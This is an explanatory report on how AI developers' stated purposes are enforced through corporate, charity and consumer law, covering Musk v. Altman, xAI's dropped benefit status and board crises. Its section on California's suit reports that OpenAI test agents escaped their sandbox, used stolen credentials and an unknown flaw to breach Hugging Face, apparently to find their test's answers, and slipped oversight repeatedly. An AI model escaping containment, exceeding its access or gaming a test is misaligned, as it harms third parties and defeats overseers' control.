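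A stock market listing greatly increases the number of people who can sue over a PBC's purpose. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the $2 million of stock required to sue is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could qualify by suing together. Without the exception for listed companies, they would need 2% of a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion, or $30 billion in shares. OpenAI is unlisted, so its stockholders still need 2%, or about $17 billion in shares at its valuation of around $852 billion.

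Other possible enforcers face different tests.

| Who might sue | Over what | What they need first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | A charity's misuse of its assets or neglect of its purpose | No personal loss or stake | The office can decide not to sue |
| Stockholders of a Delaware PBC | Directors' failure to balance the three interests | 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | Directors can satisfy the duty easily |
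| Donor | Breach of the terms of a gift | Proof that the gift had specific terms | Few donors write such terms down |
| Nonprofit director | Breach of the nonprofit's purpose | A seat on the board | The director must sue colleagues |
| Member of the public | Usually nothing to do with the purpose itself | A loss of their own, under most laws | Harm to everyone is rarely a personal loss |

### What can a stockholder's suit achieve?

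Even if a stockholder meets the threshold, directors can easily satisfy the standard for balancing. Any damages would normally go to the company, because the stockholder sues on its behalf. A court order to change the company's conduct would be more useful than damages to someone who cares about the mission.

Stockholders who think the board was too cautious can also sue. A pension fund could argue that directors who held back a model for a year had ignored stockholders' financial interests, which the law requires them to consider. The fund would find it just as hard to win, but it would have a stronger financial reason to try.

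The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's PBC and easily meets the threshold for suing, although most of its directors would in effect be suing themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would probably not meet the threshold, because its single share has no market price. It would then have to rely on its power to replace directors.

Section 367 covers claims about balancing. If OpenAI's directors considered profit in a safety decision, a stockholder could argue that they had broken the mission-only rule in the certificate. Because this claim is not about balancing, it may not require a minimum holding.

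### What can attorneys general do, and who can make them act?

An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without owning shares, having given money or having suffered harm. In California the office has the main responsibility for supervising charitable funds, as the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* emphasises. Outsiders who want a charity's purpose enforced therefore usually start by asking the attorney general to act.

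In April 2025 a coalition of about 60 nonprofits and labour advocates petitioned Bonta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* called for him to sue OpenAI and halt its restructuring. The coalition also wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to independent nonprofits. Bonta had to respond to the petition but did not have to sue, and he negotiated the restructuring agreements instead.

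LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported that Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on whether OpenAI adheres to its charitable mission. According to the Economic Security Project, members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition have since asked him to check whether OpenAI is complying with the memorandum and to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any IPO. They cannot appeal his decision, though they can publicize it or his failure to respond.

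Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a party to his lawsuit against the company. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked to be dismissed from the case, partly because the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution shields states from many suits in federal court.

Attorneys general cannot normally use these powers against a company like Anthropic, but Nevada may be an exception. The Future of Life Institute reports that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, whereas Delaware's cannot. It bases this on news reports and an announcement by Nevada's secretary of state, so the rule is worth checking against the statute before relying on it. Even if the report is right, a company could escape the rule by giving up its benefit corporation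 status, as xAI did in May 2024.

### Donors and directors

Donors usually give up control over their gifts. To sue over how a charity used the money, a donor has to show that the charity accepted it on specific terms, which can create a charitable trust. A donor who gave only because they liked the charity's mission has no more right to sue than anyone else.

A nonprofit's directors know much more about what the organisation is doing than outsiders do. California's nonprofit law lets a director sue over a breach of charitable trust. But OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court might first have to decide which state's rule applies. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would have the smallest conflict of interest in such a case.

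A board majority can enforce the purpose in quicker ways, such as dismissing the chief executive, so a lawsuit is mainly useful to outvoted directors. They would gain nothing personally by suing and would probably damage their working relationships.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in federal court in California in August 2024. His suit depended on the $38 million he had donated. The claims that reached trial were that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by moving the nonprofit's work into a for-profit business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also claimed that Microsoft had helped them.

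Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026).

Much of the dispute was about what Musk had agreed to fund. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes 2015 messages in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit focused on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

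Musk's lawyers argued that these messages had set conditions on his gifts. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. They also said he had supported the idea of a for-profit arm and had left when his co-founders refused to let him control it.

#### The rulings before the trial

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case continued. She treated the existence of a trust as an open question and did not settle it before the trial. She later let Musk's claims go to a jury, so she did not accept that only attorneys general can enforce a charitable trust. Other judges do not have to follow her on this point.

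OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years, and he filed in August 2024. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground because the two sides disputed facts that a jury should consider.

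The restructuring agreements did not stop the case either. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said in October 2025 that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a deal (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). He was right that the agreements left a donor free to sue, whatever the merits of Musk's claims.

#### The trial and the verdict

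The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and that, when they refused, he stopped funding OpenAI and tried to fold it into Tesla, his car company.

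The jury heard little about whether OpenAI's products were safe. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety, and she did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". Musk had argued that OpenAI's for-profit structure created safety risks, and she found it ironic that he was building a for-profit competitor.

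On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies, where an expert for Musk had just traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

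Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge expected the appeal to be difficult. The deadline for suing depended on a question of fact, and she thought "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn such findings.

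#### What did the court leave undecided?

Because the jury stopped at the first question on its form, the verdict left these matters open:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust and, if so, what its terms were
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman breached it
- whether Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves
- whether Microsoft aided a breach
- whether Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have defeated his claims anyway
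- what a court should order if a developer has abandoned its charitable purpose

Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the verdict was "a substantive one" and that the facts showed OpenAI to be a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury rejected Musk's account of when he could have sued, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission or whether the two men had stolen a charity.

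Time limits are a serious obstacle to enforcing a purpose, because organisations tend to drift from their purposes gradually. A donor who sues after the first small change may be unable to show a clear breach, but waiting until the breach is obvious may mean missing the deadline. California's attorney general has more time than donors do, with ten years to sue over charitable assets.

Musk's position as a competitor also complicated his case. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making a "fake takeover bid" to disrupt its future and asked the court to stop him. A claim brought for selfish motives can still be correct, and few donors without such motives could afford a case like this. But a rival may want remedies that cripple the company rather than restore its purpose. The suit still revealed much about OpenAI, including details of Altman's outside investments and Kolter's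 testimony that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had delayed models.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Six months after the verdict, Bonta himself sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, filing the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It centres on the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from the internet. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that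 they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

In August, a coalition of 15 other states demanded answers from OpenAI and criticised its lack of oversight (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September (Bonta's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

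#### What does the state allege?

California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards when it experiments with its models, that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies.

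Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety."

The state also accuses OpenAI of hiding the scale of the problem. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports an allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

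The number of incidents is probably the easiest allegation to test, since OpenAI supplied the figure. The claim about its culture is harder to prove, because a company can miss warnings either because it is in a hurry or because its staff misunderstand a new kind of system.

#### What does the state want, and how has OpenAI replied?

Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

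The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 losses of control against both defendants would bring the total to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting a million people whom OpenAI had misled would bring it to $5 billion. The orders could matter more than either figure, because a judge could specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests, and could punish it for disobeying.

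OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Lecher (2026) adds in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that OpenAI had promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning.

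If every laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI can more easily argue that it was not unusually careless, but that does not rebut the allegation that it misled the public about its precautions. A judge may decide that the new safeguards make fewer orders necessary, though the state can also cite them as evidence that better precautions were possible before July.

#### Why didn't the state sue over the mission?

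Bonta based the suit on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page lists no claim under charity law or the 2025 memorandum. In the introduction, Bonta relies on OpenAI's conduct and its public assurances about safety, but doesn't mention its charitable mission or the memorandum. The mission and the memorandum could still serve as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

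This choice makes tactical sense. A breach of the mission-only rule depends on directors' motives, which are hard to prove. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can rely on what the company did and said, without having to prove that it meant to deceive anyone. Public nuisance law lets him ask a judge to deal with a continuing danger before it injures more people. A victory under these laws would also pressure Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are not parties to the memorandum.

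A charity case would have been awkward for Bonta too. He had agreed only a year earlier not to oppose OpenAI's new structure, and the Foundation has become very wealthy under it. He would have had to explain how OpenAI had harmed the charity's purpose while the charity's assets grew. The present suit is awkward too, because he is seeking penalties from a charity whose assets he is supposed to protect.

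The state could therefore win without any ruling on whether OpenAI's purpose has legal force. To get such a ruling, Bonta could bring a separate claim under the memorandum in the same San Francisco court.

### When does a mission become a misleading promise?

The Unfair Competition Law is a consumer protection law. Such laws do not require a company to have a purpose or to follow it, but they forbid the company to mislead people about what it is doing. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar ban on deceptive practices nationally.

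A mission statement alone is usually too vague to break these laws. Nobody can easily prove that OpenAI is failing to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, especially since OpenAI does not claim to have built AGI yet. Investigators can, however, check a statement about how a company tests its models against the company's records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had failed to notice hundreds of agents attacking another company. The mission can strengthen such a case by giving people a reason to trust the more specific assurances.

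Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, relies on the same combination of deception and public nuisance. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing it to the public, including children. In its complaint, the office attributes the alleged harms to a "quest to win the AI arms race" and to make large fortunes. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. According to Boone, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time California filed its case.

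An unfortunate side effect of deception law is that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Investigators can check a developer's conduct against detailed published safety procedures, but they have very little to check if it only says it acts "responsibly." State laws such as California's SB 53 partly correct this by requiring developers to publish a safety framework.

#### Can outsiders use these laws?

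Four nonprofits are trying to enforce AI developers' stated purposes through a case they brought in San Francisco in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and their fellow plaintiffs argue in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no realistic plan for controlling their systems and "must be stopped".

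Unlike an attorney general, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. That rule excludes most people who only fear what AI might do. Campaigning organisations may be able to meet this test, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can do so if it had to spend its own resources on countering the practice. The AI developers could reply that these groups would have warned the public about AI anyway.

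The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate that AI's future has about a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. These warnings make it harder for the companies to claim that the dangers were unforeseeable. But developers will have a reason to stop giving frank warnings if courts treat them mainly as evidence against the people who give them.

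#### What can investors claim?

Securities law forbids companies that sell shares from making false or misleading statements about matters a reasonable investor would consider important. Buyers who lose money as a result can sue without having to meet Delaware's $2 million threshold.

Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over a company's broad statements of principle. Goldman Sachs shareholders sued the bank for more than a decade over statements such as its claim that its clients' interests always came first. In 2021 the US Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic such statements were when judging whether they had affected the share price. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not continue as a class, which greatly reduced the risk to the bank.

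Anthropic has made more specific statements to its investors, including that it will keep advertising out of its Claude models. Breaking that promise years later would not by itself be fraud, since companies may change their plans. If internal records showed that Anthropic was already planning advertisements when it sold the shares, buyers who lost money would have a much stronger claim.

Investors can recover only their own losses, so this law offers limited protection for a developer's purpose. Investors could sue a developer that sacrificed profit for its purpose without warning them about the cost. They would have nothing to sue over if a developer abandoned its purpose but announced the change before selling any shares.

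## How can a purpose be changed or worn away?

A company can lawfully delete its purpose from its certificate of incorporation. It can also keep the wording but gradually stop pursuing the purpose. Because this drift, unlike an amendment, requires no vote and leaves no dated record, outsiders may struggle to say when it began, as Musk's lawyers did at trial.

### Amending the certificate

Section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, lets a company change its "corporate powers and purposes" in the same way as most other provisions of its certificate. The board passes a resolution proposing the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A class of shares gets a separate vote if the amendment would harm that class's own rights,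 but a new purpose ordinarily does not affect those rights.

Founders can require more than a bare majority to change the purpose. If a certificate sets the threshold at 80% of the votes, removing that threshold also takes 80%, so a bare majority cannot delete it first and then change the purpose.

Without such a provision, a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation by a majority vote. Amendments in 2020 cut the required vote from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one (Micheletti, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). Holders of just over a third of the shares could previously keep a company a PBC, but now they need half. Law firms mostly discussed the change as making it easier to become a PBC. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies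 Delaware’s Status* (2020), for example, called Delaware the friendliest place to form a PBC or convert into one.

At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough for stockholders to approve the amendment, unless the certificate requires more. But the board has to propose it first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills four of the board's seven seats. As long as the trust keeps those seats filled, its directors could block the change by refusing to propose it.

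### Why a charity's assets stay tied to its purpose

On paper, a nonprofit can change its purpose more easily than a company can. A Delaware nonprofit without stock needs only a majority of its governing body to agree, unless its certificate also requires its members' approval. Under that default rule, six of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors would be enough, although they would have to notify California's attorney general.

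Changing how a charity may use its existing assets is harder. California courts treat a charity's property as held in trust for the purposes the charity had when it received the property, so amending those purposes later does not free the property for other uses. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Los Angeles nonprofit had leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics for the poor. A California appeals court accepted that clinics were a worthy cause but held that the nonprofit could not give up running a hospital, because its articles committed it to doing so. OpenAI's abandoned plan to move its nonprofit into separate charitable work raised a similar question.

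A charity may still sell property for a fair price, but it must then use the proceeds for the same purpose. This rule protects the charity's wealth better than it controls how the business it sold behaves. The OpenAI Foundation must use its shares for its mission whatever happens to the company, but that duty alone would not make the company careful.

Under Section 363 of the Delaware Code, a nonprofit without stock also cannot merge with a PBC, even one with a similar mission. If a charitable purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect the assets to a purpose close to the original, under a doctrine called *cy pres*. The charity's directors have to persuade a judge that circumstances have changed, whereas a PBC's directors have to persuade only its stockholders to change its purpose.

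### How xAI dropped its purpose

Elon Musk's xAI adopted a public benefit purpose and gave it up about thirteen months later. Sources disagree about the adoption date. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. filed ordinary for-profit articles on 9 March 2023 and had filed no amendment by 14 April. The Future of Life Institute, relying on research by the legal group LASST, says xAI became a benefit corporation in April. Both can be right if xAI amended its articles later that month. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* mentions a filing in late November, but it relies on another outlet's report. April is the better-supported date, and the November document may have been a later filing that repeated the purpose.

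Sources also conflict over the wording. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI's registered purpose as advancing scientific discovery and understanding the universe. Gizmodo had earlier quoted a broader aim from the Nevada filing, a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and the institute later adopted that version. The filing's wording committed xAI to nothing specific about AI.

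A Nevada company gives up benefit corporation status by deleting the statement of that status from its articles. The Nevada Revised Statutes require approval from at least two-thirds of each class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. This threshold is higher than Delaware's, but xAI still met it in May 2024. A supermajority rule protects a purpose only when enough shareholders want to keep it, and a young company with a dominant founder and a few friendly investors can probably get two-thirds approval without much trouble.

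xAI told almost nobody that it had stopped being a benefit corporation. After suing OpenAI in November 2024, it continued to describe itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025. That month Fortune (2025) also listed it among the AI companies with this legal form. The change became public in August 2025, fifteen months after it was made. The court filings may have been a lawyer's mistake rather than an attempt to mislead. But if xAI's own lawyers did not know that it had dropped its purpose, the purpose was probably not guiding many decisions.

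By then xAI had bought X, formerly Twitter, and SpaceX bought the combined business on 2 February 2026, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Common Control Troika*. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the $1.25 trillion at $250 billion. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Because xAI had already given up its benefit status, the sale put no public purpose at risk. Even if xAI had kept that status, a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can cast every vote needed to remove it.

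### Drift without an amendment

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures largely to resist shareholders who want more profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that the companies may have guarded against the wrong people.

The chapter starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about publicly traded companies. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. Many shareholders would prefer the company to stay clean, but each has too few votes to affect the result, so each may as well take the money. Directors who foresee this can have the company pollute before any bid, to keep the share price high enough to deter one. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". Their remedies, such as shares with extra votes, move power from ordinary shareholders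 to the board or a controlling owner.

A private AI company has few ordinary shareholders, but it does have employees and suppliers it cannot replace, and it has often paid them in shares because it lacked the cash. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". Employees on a salary and suppliers with a fixed contract want the company to be stable, since they would lose a job or a customer if it failed. Shares give the same people a large gain if a risky strategy succeeds. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also bring the company to a halt by leaving.

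#### Investors

Venture capital funds have a reason to favour risk, because they spread their money over many companies in the hope that one or two will succeed enormously. They can press for changes by declining to invest. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", according to Fortune. The company kept the nonprofit but dropped the profit caps. Gadinis (2026) writes in lecture slides on AI and corporate law that, under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit's board keeps formal control "until investors overwhelm it".

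#### Staff

In February 2024 OpenAI let employees sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation the year before. When the board fired Altman three months earlier, outside investors were pulling out of employee share deals and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. Staff who threatened to resign were therefore also protecting a great deal of their own money.

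#### Suppliers

Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. A supplier with that much power may not need to make threats, because directors will consider its reaction before they act. Some suppliers are also competitors. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) quotes SpaceX's disclosure that it agreed in May 2026 to provide Anthropic with computing capacity, three months after it bought xAI. If Anthropic slowed down for safety's sake, it would still depend partly on a rival for computing capacity.

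#### Business partners

During the same crisis, Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, which made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and also built its own products on OpenAI's models. Its share price fell when news of the firing broke. Partners can therefore pass on pressure from their own shareholders, who have not bought shares in the AI developer and have no obligation to its mission.

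### How strong is the argument?

The chapter explains why a board with full legal authority to dismiss its chief executive lost within days, which a list of voting rights cannot do. But it draws mostly on that one episode, and its account of the cause is openly speculative. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board explained so little. Their shares gave them a motive to speak out, but nobody has shown how many would have stayed quiet without the shares.

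Staff do not always push towards profit either. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and others were among those who asked the attorneys general to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. Engineers are hard to replace, which gives them enough leverage to save a chief executive's job but could also let them refuse to work on a model they consider dangerous.

Anthropic has gained public shareholders since 2025, which also complicates the argument. The pressures Hart and Zingales described could return, although the founders' votes make a hostile bid unlikely to succeed. Staff and suppliers still have influence, and the listing has made it easier for employees to sell their shares.

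Anthropic's legal advisers said that the company, and groups of its stockholders with large enough stakes, could sue to enforce the LTBT's terms. Stockholders have a reason to sue trustees who cost them money, but very little reason to sue trustees who allow a profitable but unsafe strategy, because stockholders often gain when the company drifts from its purpose.

### When is a change an adaptation?

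Some changes are consistent with the original purpose. OpenAI's original certificate committed it to open-sourcing its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". If publishing a powerful model would help people build weapons, a company that cared about the public would have to publish less than its founders had expected. OpenAI also argues that donations could never have paid for AGI, and that a nonprofit that refused outside investment would therefore have kept its principles but lost any influence over the technology.

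The argument about money is incomplete. OpenAI needed billions of dollars because it had decided to compete at the frontier, but its Charter also allows it to fulfil the mission by helping others. A company can easily come to treat one way of serving its purpose as the purpose itself.

*Cy pres* suggests a fairer test than whether the wording has changed. A court applying it asks why the old purpose became unworkable and how close the new purpose is to the old one. For a company, one should also ask whether another safeguard replaced the lost one and whether outsiders learned of the change in time to object. The table applies these questions to two changes.

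| Question | OpenAI adopts a capped-profit structure, 2019 | xAI drops its benefit status, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What had changed? | The expected cost of computing and staff had reached billions of dollars | xAI gave no public reason |
| Did the original aim survive? | Yes, and it ranked above investors' returns | Not in the company's articles |
| What replaced the lost safeguard? | Profit caps, nonprofit control and limits on directors' financial stakes | Nothing that xAI has disclosed |
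| Did outsiders know in time? | OpenAI announced the structure when it adopted it | No, the news took fifteen months to emerge |

xAI's change looks like abandonment, although its purpose had been so vague that the public lost little. OpenAI's looks like a reasonable adaptation. Yet it also allowed OpenAI to pay staff and Microsoft in equity, which on the Harvard chapter's account is what later overwhelmed the board. A change can pass every question in the table and still start a drift.

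It helps to look at a company's revisions to its commitments together and ask who benefited. A developer that is really learning from evidence should sometimes find that a commitment was too weak and tighten it, even to its own disadvantage. If its investors wanted every revision, new evidence probably doesn't explain them. OpenAI's record is mixed by this measure. It loosened its limits on profit in 2019 and again in 2025, but it gave its Safety and Security Committee more authority in 2024, before the attorneys general made the mission-only rule a condition of its restructuring.

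## Have purposes changed costly decisions?

A company can change its stated commitments without changing its behavior, and vice versa, so the history of its documents is only indirect evidence about its conduct. Its decisions are better evidence, but most of them reveal little, because any company will release a safe and profitable product whatever purpose is written in its certificate of incorporation.

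A fair test of whether a purpose constrained a decision has three conditions:

- The decision was costly, judged by what the people making it could expect at the time.
- They invoked the purpose when they decided, and not only afterwards.
- Someone had power over the decision because of the purpose.

Requiring a cost excludes decisions that any business would have made. The timing matters because a company can easily think of a noble reason later. The condition about power distinguishes a purpose that binds the company from one that its executives happen to believe in. If a chief executive gives up revenue for safety when nobody could have required it, the decision is good evidence about that person, but the next chief executive may decide differently.

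### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reconstructs the five days that followed. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. By 18 November the press was reporting that the directors wanted both men back. On 20 November Microsoft announced that the two would lead a new laboratory there, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Two days later Altman was chief executive again under a new board, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director kept from the old one.

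The decision was clearly costly, since it nearly emptied the company, but it is less clear whether the directors made it for the sake of the mission. In the announcement, they said that OpenAI's structure existed to advance its mission and that they remained committed to that mission. But the reason they gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they did not mention a dangerous model or a rushed release.

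Witnesses at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit gave much the same reason under oath. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, described a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to CBS News, and said there had been no single cause. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, confirmed writing the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

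Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government reports that she accused Musk. She more likely meant Altman, because she joined OpenAI after Musk had left its board. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

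The testimony does not show that the directors acted only because of the mission, since an ordinary company's board might also dismiss a chief executive who misled it. But the complaint about oversight is connected to the mission, because the nonprofit's board had to make sure that the mission outranked investors' returns and could not do so if the chief executive withheld information from it.

The condition about power is easier to judge. Investors in a typical start-up take board seats and often hold most of the votes, as Fan and Nguyen explain. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, so the directors could dismiss Altman without asking anyone with money at stake. They could do this only because a charity controlled OpenAI's business.

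The directors could not make the decision last. Staff also appealed to the mission, writing to the directors that the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company". According to the letter, directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. If that account is accurate, the directors went about as far as a board can in putting a purpose first, and nearly the whole workforce rejected their position. Sutskever himself signed the letter. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

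### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, a promise that would have been expensive to keep.

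The promise was smaller than it sounds because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that power grew tenfold over the four years, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not explain how outsiders could check whether the team was getting its share.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. The company said it would integrate the team's work into its wider research.

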